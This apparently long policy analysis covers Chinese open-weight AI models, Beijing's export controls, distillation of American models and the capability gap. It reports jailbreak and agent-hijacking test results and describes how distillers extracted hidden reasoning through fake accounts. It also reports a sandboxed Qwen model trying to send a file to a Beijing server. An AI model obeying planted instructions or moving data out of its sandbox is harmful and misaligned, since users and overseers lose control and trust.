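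Publishing model weights also attracts users abroad, including some who might hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Fortune reports that the American programming tool Cursor built one of its agents partly on a Kimi model and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese developers the global default for open weights and attributes this mainly to price, but also to American companies' irregular open releases. Publishing a model does not guarantee wide use, however. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in late 2025, had a tenth as many downloads after its first month as R1 had after its own.

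The companies want these users but also want to keep some of the income. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence requires a business that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Zhipu dropped the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2, and some large hosts of GLM-5.3 must now pass a Zhipu security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The review could give Zhipu back a little of the control it loses by publishing the model, at least over hosts that obey the licence.

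The Decoder (2026) reported that Moonshot published K3's technical report and some of its software for running agents along with the weights. Publishing work that other researchers can read and build on probably helps a company recruit, though the effect on recruiting is harder to measure than downloads.

Chinese officials have also encouraged open-weight release. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Beijing Municipal Government promoted K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. But Xi also warned about AI in the same speech, and the central government may yet limit what companies can publish.

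### DeepSeek and the pace of releases

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse it. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, writes that the company shipped R1 irrevocably "the moment it was at all viable to do so", with hardly any regard for safety testing. He thinks this made DeepSeek look closer to its American rivals than it was, because they had spent more time on their models after finishing them. If he is right, a follower can gain prestige by testing less, and a leader whose lead appears to shrink may feel pressed to hurry.

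DeepSeek has continued to publish weights. UK AISI chose V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 to represent the best open-weight hacking ability. Competitors' tables list versions of V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash numbered 0813 and 1017, which look like dates in August and October and suggest frequent updates. In Zhipu's table, the 0813 version of V4-Pro scores 83.3% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, just below GLM-5.3's 84.5%. Zhipu held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks because of abilities like these. With models this strong, DeepSeek's habit of releasing immediately would carry more risk than it did with R1.

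Nikkei counted 16 Chinese models released in September 2026 by ten companies, including Tencent and Xiaomi, an average of 1.6 per company. NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 American releases that month and names five big developers, an average of two or more per company. However, the American figure includes updates, variants and versions with different reasoning settings, and neither count is limited to frontier models. The counts show that companies in both countries release often, but not which side is in more of a hurry or whether any company tested less as a result.

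### Tests of Chinese models' safeguards

In CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any extra filters in DeepSeek's own service. That is the right test for weights that anyone can download, though it may understate the protection that DeepSeek's direct customers get.

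CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the Commerce Secretary used the study to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later findings are more mixed, which makes them easier to trust. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. People who run the weights themselves can get around any safeguards, so these improvements mainly protect customers of hosted services and the people those customers might otherwise harm.

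Chinese developers publish a good deal about what their models can do. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three hacking tests for GLM-5.3 and several competitors. It explains the time limits and how Zhipu kept the model from looking up answers online, and acknowledges that hacking skills developed "faster than we expected". It doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 refuses dangerous requests or how easily users can jailbreak it. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with its unfiltered version is more unusual because it lets outsiders judge how well a precaution worked. Other developers that filter their training data could publish the same comparison at little risk.

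### Whether open weights defeat restricted release

In April, Mythos Preview was the only model to have completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Less than four months later, anyone with enough hardware could download another model that had completed it. After GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to The Decoder, AISI believes they pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On this view, attackers will use other models however carefully Anthropic and OpenAI vet their users.

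The evidence so far supports a weaker claim. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, a weaker Claude model that AISI compared with Mythos Preview in April. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found that the strongest proprietary models were still clearly better at turning technical skill into sustained success on the hardest tasks. Open weights limit how long a restriction stays useful, but a few months can be enough for defenders who patch quickly.

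Hardware requirements also keep some people from running open-weight models themselves. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for the model of that name, still far more than a home graphics card can hold. A casual criminal would have to rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor accounts and refuse service. A well-funded group can run the model privately, so the people who escape supervision most completely include some of the most dangerous.

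Defenders gain as well, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows most clearly. Axios reports that safeguards on American frontier models blocked the company's requests for help in investigating what OpenAI's models had done, so it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Zhipu says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Project Glasswing showed that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty, so more scanning may mostly add to the backlog of repairs. Moonshot's argument is stronger for old or obscure systems that nobody else would inspect, such as those a hospital has set up for itself. Moonshot's own filtering weakens that argument a little, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

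Public weights also allow research that a proprietary model does not. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent group tested K3 on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter active, and on another host without it. Outsiders can compare Fable 5 with and without its classifiers only if Anthropic agrees.

The effect on competition is harder to judge. Any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Customers benefit, and no single supplier can cut them off in the way the US government cut off access to Fable 5 in June. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, fears that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", though he also thought K3 was a very good model. The safety concern is that cheap, strong substitutes give proprietary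 developers another reason to hurry. In Gan's ideal case, developers share all their research at once, which removes the reward for being first, but publishing a finished model leaves that reward in place.

As a remedy, the Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each only after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. K3 had such an evaluation four days before its weights were due, but neither AISI nor CAISI had any power to delay the release.

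## Beijing's influence over Chinese developers and the move to closed models

The Chinese government had far more power than AISI or CAISI to delay Kimi K3, but its officials promoted the model instead. Three months later, the government proposed export controls on advanced AI technology, and in November Alibaba kept the weights of its best model private. The text of the proposal and Alibaba's earlier releases suggest that commercial reasons mattered more than government policy in Alibaba's decision, though officials probably influenced what the company trained the model to do.

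### Degrees of state influence

A developer is state-linked if a government owns, funds or directs it, or must approve its releases or investors. Every Chinese company with a public chatbot meets this definition, because it must register the service before launching it. The companies differ in who funds them and how closely officials are involved.

Zhipu has the clearest financial links to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and in March 2025 alone state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million). It also has private shareholders, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

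The state owns very little of ByteDance or Alibaba. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that a fund under the internet regulator had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. These small stakes, known as "golden shares", can give officials a voice in decisions. Both are in businesses that run media apps, so they are better evidence of state control over content than over model releases. Alibaba has also been something of a national champion since 2017, when the science ministry chose it to lead a national platform for AI in city management.

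Moonshot's best-known backers are private companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Officials reportedly told Moonshot in 2026 to seek approval before accepting foreign capital. This would give the state a say in how fast the company can grow, even without owning a stake in it.

A hedge fund funded DeepSeek's early models, but officials took a close interest in the company after R1 made it famous. The Information reported in March 2025 that provincial officials were screening its potential investors and that some employees could not travel abroad freely. That August, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips had delayed the model. If so, state influence delayed a release because of industrial policy, not safety.

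State laboratories are more directly part of the government's research system. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city government's support, develops the Intern family of models and publishes many of their weights. It depends much less on sales than the companies do. In 2025 it worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, on a framework for severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. China's five leading developers are all regulated businesses rather than state laboratories, and they compete for customers as American developers do.

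### Registration before public release

Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register the service, before offering it to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A 2024 technical standard, which a similar national standard has since replaced, explains what the assessment covers:

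- **Training data.** Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen samples, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, false information, and breaches of privacy and business secrets. It also advises developers to watch for malware, biological weapons and AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but sets no test for these dangers. A model could therefore pass by avoiding forbidden subjects even if it was very good at breaking into computers, an ability that AISI and CAISI did test in K3.

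Registration can take months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed on its first attempt, received no clear explanation, and had to ask its peers what to change. Foreign companies also need approval. In July 2026, the regulator cleared Apple's AI service for Chinese iPhones, which uses models from Alibaba and Baidu, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). Apple had launched the service in the United States in October 2024. Trade tensions may explain part of the delay.

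Established developers release new models too often to wait that long for each one. The requirement also exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it as a service to the Chinese public. It is therefore a poor safeguard against the release of dangerous weights.

Chinese companies usually don't publish their own safety tests either. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for 3.6% of 857 models, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. That count includes many small models and variants, so it probably overstates how often the strongest models are released without published tests. Companies may also run tests that they don't publish.

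The government has begun to pay more attention to dangerous capabilities. In early November the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. An NDRC official said the agency intended to build security measures into development, which would go further than assessing a finished chatbot.

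### Which of the 2026 measures became rules

In his July speech praising open source, Xi Jinping also warned about how fast AI was advancing. That summer he called for "precise and effective" governance of AI, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). A company could take either the praise or the warning as guidance, but by then officials were discussing limits on what companies could offer abroad.

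Three people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). The talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

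Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model may also have encouraged Beijing to treat Chinese models as strategic assets.

Only some of these ideas had become binding by mid-November:

| 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
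| April | The NDRC orders Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders | Binding order on one deal |
| June | New rules tighten control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data | Issued as rules |
| June–July | The Ministry of Commerce discusses limiting foreign access to top models | Discussion, followed by a narrower proposal in October |
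| During the year | Officials tell Moonshot to seek approval for foreign capital | Reported instruction to one company |
| October 16 | Two ministries propose adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list | Draft |
| October 16 | Exporters of those technologies must register beforehand | In force |

The Manus order has probably affected other start-ups. Founders can no longer count on selling to an American company, and the authorities have been investigating other AI start-ups that moved abroad. This gives the state influence over companies in which it owns no shares.

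### What the proposed export controls would cover

China's commerce and science ministries jointly proposed the October controls in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The 23 AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would ban some exports, including technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence for others, including technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. According to Ding and Anderson, it could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that count as "world-leading".

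The ministry's spokesperson gave a fairly permissive account of what this would mean in practice, which Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| Way of offering a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or hosted software | Outside the controls |
| Small version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Publishing the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
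| Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Other installation on machines abroad | Needs a licence |

With an automatic licence, a company can export almost as soon as it has filed the paperwork. The draft also excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. It is therefore much milder than the restrictions officials discussed in the summer, and milder than a proposal from a group of Chinese legal experts in May. The experts suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on releasing the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or at least outside China.

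The draft might even encourage some companies to publish sooner. If the controls stop applying to technology once it is public, a company that publishes its model before the rules take effect will not need to apply for a licence later. This advantage is small while licences for open-source release are automatic, but it would grow if companies expected officials to tighten the rules.

In the meantime, exporters must register if they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner. According to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), they must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When registering, they must state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. This gives officials a record of what is leaving the country before they settle the final rules. It isn't clear whether publishing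 weights under an open licence counts as licensing the technology for use abroad.

The ban on exporting malicious-code technology leaves the most room for interpretation. It could cover only tools that companies build for cyberattacks, or it might cover any open-weight model that writes good exploits. An automatic licence would not help if the export itself is illegal. A developer can reduce the risk of being covered by making its model worse at cyberattacks, as several have now done.

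### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on November 16, the day after the public comment period on the draft ended. Customers can use the model through Alibaba's apps and API, but they can't download it. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them for each token. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that on Alibaba's own charts, the model narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test called DeepSWE, by 75.7 to 74.2, but scored only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well behind Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1. Arena.ai, which ranks models by users' votes, provisionally put it first among Chinese models.

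Alibaba had already kept almost all its largest models closed, though the decision looked like a break with its past because its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. It had sold the Max line only through its own services since January 2025, while publishing the weights of smaller models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it published in August 2026.

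Competition seems to have been part of the reason for that exception. Moonshot and Zhipu had been taking turns to lead the open-weight rankings while Alibaba kept its best models closed. On July 19, three days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights soon, a form of release it could not reverse. It still reserved some features for paying customers. The published version could not read images or video or take in a million tokens at once, as Alibaba's hosted version could. Large companies that wanted to sell access to the published version needed a separate licence.

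Alibaba has commercial reasons to go back to closed flagship models. It runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, and if it publishes a model's weights, other hosts can sell the same model without having paid to train it. AI Central, a newsletter, describes a "freemium" approach in which Alibaba attracts users with free models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserves the most capable versions for those who pay. Its plan to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models fits this approach. Alibaba also has to pay for data centres, and aims to have 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

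Withholding the weights also has a drawback. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Foreign customers who worry about such transfers cannot run Qwen4-Max on their own servers instead of Alibaba's.

The argument that government policy motivated Alibaba depends mainly on timing. Alibaba published its best model in August, the government then proposed export controls, and Alibaba withheld its next model in November. Alibaba had attended the summer meetings, so it knew that officials were considering limits on open models too. The draft controls would not cover selling access through an API, but publishing weights would require at least an automatic licence.

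But the draft would not have prevented Alibaba from publishing Qwen4-Max unless the model fell under the ban on malicious-code technology. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, while the draft was open for comment. The two companies' businesses explain the difference better. Alibaba sells computing power, but Moonshot doesn't have enough to serve everyone who wants its models. ByteDance also has large data centres and keeps its strongest models closed, while Zhipu and DeepSeek, which have no comparable cloud business, publish theirs. Officials may have spoken to Alibaba privately, but its business could explain the decision even if they didn't.

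### Official influence on hacking skills

Officials probably had more influence on how Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max. The company removed data meant to improve the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in October, and Tencent limited the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defence in November. The three competitors took these similar precautions within about four weeks of one another.

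Much of this work must predate the October 16 draft, but the ministry had already consulted major companies, so at least some of them knew to expect it. Alibaba's precaution is also easier to explain if it expected the ban, because filtering matters less for a model whose weights stay private. The company may also have wanted the smaller Qwen4 models to be safe to publish, if it trains them on the same data.

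The companies had other reasons to act. The security company CrowdStrike found in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' hacking skills, and soon their biological skills, would become good enough to do real harm.

It is harder to tell how much safer the new models are. Alibaba relies on its own experts, who concluded in a review that Qwen4-Max was much better at defence and significantly safer against offensive use. Its internal tests found no evidence that the model would greatly help users with dangerous tasks. Moonshot did publish a comparison with an unfiltered version of its model, which showed that filtering had only a modest effect. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness,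 but "not perfect".

### Whether the state speeds up or slows down releases

The Chinese state speeds up the release of models in some ways and slows it in others. Public money and official praise help companies build models and encourage them to publish the weights. Registration slows a company's first launch in China, although experienced developers still release new models very often. Limits on foreign investment leave start-ups with less money, which could slow their research or make them hurry to earn revenue. The government's request that DeepSeek use Huawei's chips appears to have caused a longer delay than any safety rule did.

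Very little of this pressure has so far given developers more time to test for dangerous capabilities. The draft export controls could change that, because companies would have to find out whether their models can do what the ban covers. But companies could also train models to do badly on hacking tests and then publish them as quickly as before. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research organisation, thinks Beijing will at some point have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous", according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Restricting those models would mean giving up part of the openness that made Chinese AI popular abroad.

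Washington has intervened more abruptly than Beijing. In June it treated foreigners' online use of Anthropic's models as an export, whereas Beijing's draft expressly does not treat such use as an export. Beijing has relied more on funding, approvals and consultation before it publishes a rule, so outsiders are less likely to find out when it does delay a model.

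## Distillation, restricted access and the gap between American and Chinese models

American companies accuse their Chinese rivals of catching up partly by copying American models through distillation, and in 2026 they put much more effort into preventing it. They argue that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without safeguards. Supporters of a long American lead also argue that a developer that is months ahead has time to be careful. The evidence is considerably better for the first argument.

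### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model (the student) sends a large collection of prompts, such as programming tasks and mathematics problems, to the stronger model (the teacher) through an app or API, as any customer would. The developer saves the responses, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest itself. The teacher can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude do this so that DeepSeek could reward its own model for good answers during reinforcement learning.

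Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, usually through accounts that hide the company's identity.

The most valuable material is the teacher's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, because it contains steps that the answer leaves out. Reasoning helps with almost any task, so a student can learn about more than the prompts covered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject.

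Distillation transfers safeguards badly, because classifiers, monitoring and account checks are separate from the teacher model and a student model cannot learn them from the teacher's answers. It may also transfer breadth of ability badly. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi regards GLM-5.2 as distilled from Claude and says it generalised less well than its benchmark scores suggest.

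A Chinese model might lack safeguards even without distillation, because every developer has to build its own and users can strip them from open weights. Distillation mainly makes strong, poorly protected models appear sooner.

### The accusations and the evidence

In early 2025 OpenAI investigated DeepSeek and said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

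The figures Anthropic published in September were much larger. They cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
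| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers and saving the exchanges for training. It said Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, including surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic thinks was connected to the Chinese army. If this is right, people who tested these companies' hosted services may sometimes have been testing Claude instead. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

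In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers also dispute that distillation explains their progress.

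There is fairly good evidence that the companies queried Claude on a large scale. Anthropic matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other providers saw the same actors on their platforms. But Anthropic has not published the records, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It also supports export controls on chips, and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

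The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese development, has much less support. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, after that period ended and long after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong. They also wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because the US government's order of June 12 interrupted access, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch and could have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training.

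The number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved a model. Alibaba used Claude partly to build its own training infrastructure, and some of Moonshot's traffic served customers. EconoTimes points out that none of the published figures shows how much of China's progress came from distillation. K3 briefly ranked above Fable 5 in front-end coding, which it would be unlikely to do just by imitating Fable. American companies have also used distillation on each other's models. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

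### Defences against distillation

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. This ban depends on where a customer is and who owns it, whereas the June order covered every foreign national. Proxy services get around the ban by reselling access through fake accounts, and one ran more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic therefore asks users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and bans those who fail.

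Anthropic also hides Claude's full reasoning and shows customers a summary. Distillers found ways to make Claude reveal the rest, so newer Claude models restrict how stored reasoning can move between accounts and models. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract the reasoning and other systems to find patterns across accounts, since a request that seems harmless by itself may be one of thousands in a distillation campaign.

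In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that these methods had cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in the company's own tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra.

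Anthropic's figure covers only its own platform, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out, and distillers can go elsewhere. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of its safeguards. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker protection. One developer's defences therefore achieve less when a comparable model is easier to copy.

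No one outside the companies knows whether the remaining 1% to 10% is enough. If Anthropic's defences cut a campaign the size of Alibaba's to that level, 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges would remain, which is 10 to 100 times the 150,000 that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of in February. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also warns that some defences look effective only because researchers test them immediately after distillation.

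### What honest users and researchers lose

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. A business that sends a million requests a month could still have hundreds blocked. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Some developers had to rewrite software that depended on editing earlier parts of a conversation. Honest customers in China, or at a Chinese company's office in Singapore, cannot buy access.

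Anthropic has also given up some income. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At Fable 5's launch prices, a trillion tokens cost $10 million to $50 million, so the income from several trillion would be small compared with Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The company also gains commercially if rivals find Claude harder to copy.

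Outside researchers may lose more than customers do when a developer shows only a summary of a model's reasoning. The full reasoning can reveal that the model is planning to deceive someone or has recognized that it is being tested, and OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning for these signs. Outside researchers cannot make the same checks from a summary.

Safety researchers may look like distillers because automated safety tests can produce similar traffic. The US agencies' warning signs include constant use without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies suggest that developers alter the answers they give suspected distillers, or switch them to weaker models without telling them. A researcher whom a developer wrongly suspected could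 then publish results about the wrong model. If the developer blocked the request instead, the researcher would at least know there was a problem.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the best proprietary models could do what the best open-weight models can do now. They are only a rough guide to the gap between American and Chinese models, because Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen4-Max private and Meta has published those of Muse Spark Open.

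Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* gives estimates by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports AISI's estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Barry gives Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

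| Estimate | Date | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tveit Ihle | By June 2026 | Chinese and American models on public tests | 4–6 |
| Tveit Ihle | By June 2026 | The same comparison on private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against earlier proprietary models | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task that models complete half the time, from METR's data | 4.4 |
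| Epoch AI | After GLM-5.3's August release | GLM-5.3 against earlier proprietary models, on hacking tests only | 6–7 |

In November, Tom's Hardware presented the Epoch AI figure as a general difference in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Barry measured only cybersecurity.

Tom's Hardware also reported Mozilla's September estimate of the gap as three to six months, though Mozilla's calculated figure was 4.4 months. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in roughly a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

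The measured gap depends heavily on the kind of test. Developers can prepare for public questions, even unintentionally, and Tveit Ihle's estimate of the gap nearly doubled when he used private ones. The gap also widened when Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in October. For the first time, 60% of the index's weight came from private questions or hidden answers, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The best Chinese model had been 3 points behind the leader on the previous version. On the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the August version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, and 32 on the October one, although the model had not changed.

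In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap appeared to widen from 3 points to 18 within weeks, but 9 of the 15 extra points came from the new test. The other 6 came from Anthropic's release of a stronger model. The index does not convert points into months. Tom's Hardware's figure of up to nine months is a forecast of what might happen if chip rules and distillation defences hold Chinese developers back further.

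### Chip rules and distillation defences

Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Bloomberg reported that the region now has spare data-centre capacity. Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. Tom's Hardware, which describes both reports, treats Zhipu's delay as an allegation. It also cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with American companies' efforts to hide their models' reasoning.

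Domestic chips can replace only part of what Chinese companies have lost. According to aicentral's *A week of new models*, DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei and Cambricon chips. DeepSeek estimated in April that it was three to six months behind the frontier. But by Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's Rubin R200 is nominally about 25 times as fast at running models as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

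The two kinds of restriction interact. Distillation saves computing power, so it is most attractive to a company short of chips. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. Training a model on the harvested data does require them, but collecting the data mostly uses the chips that run the teacher model.

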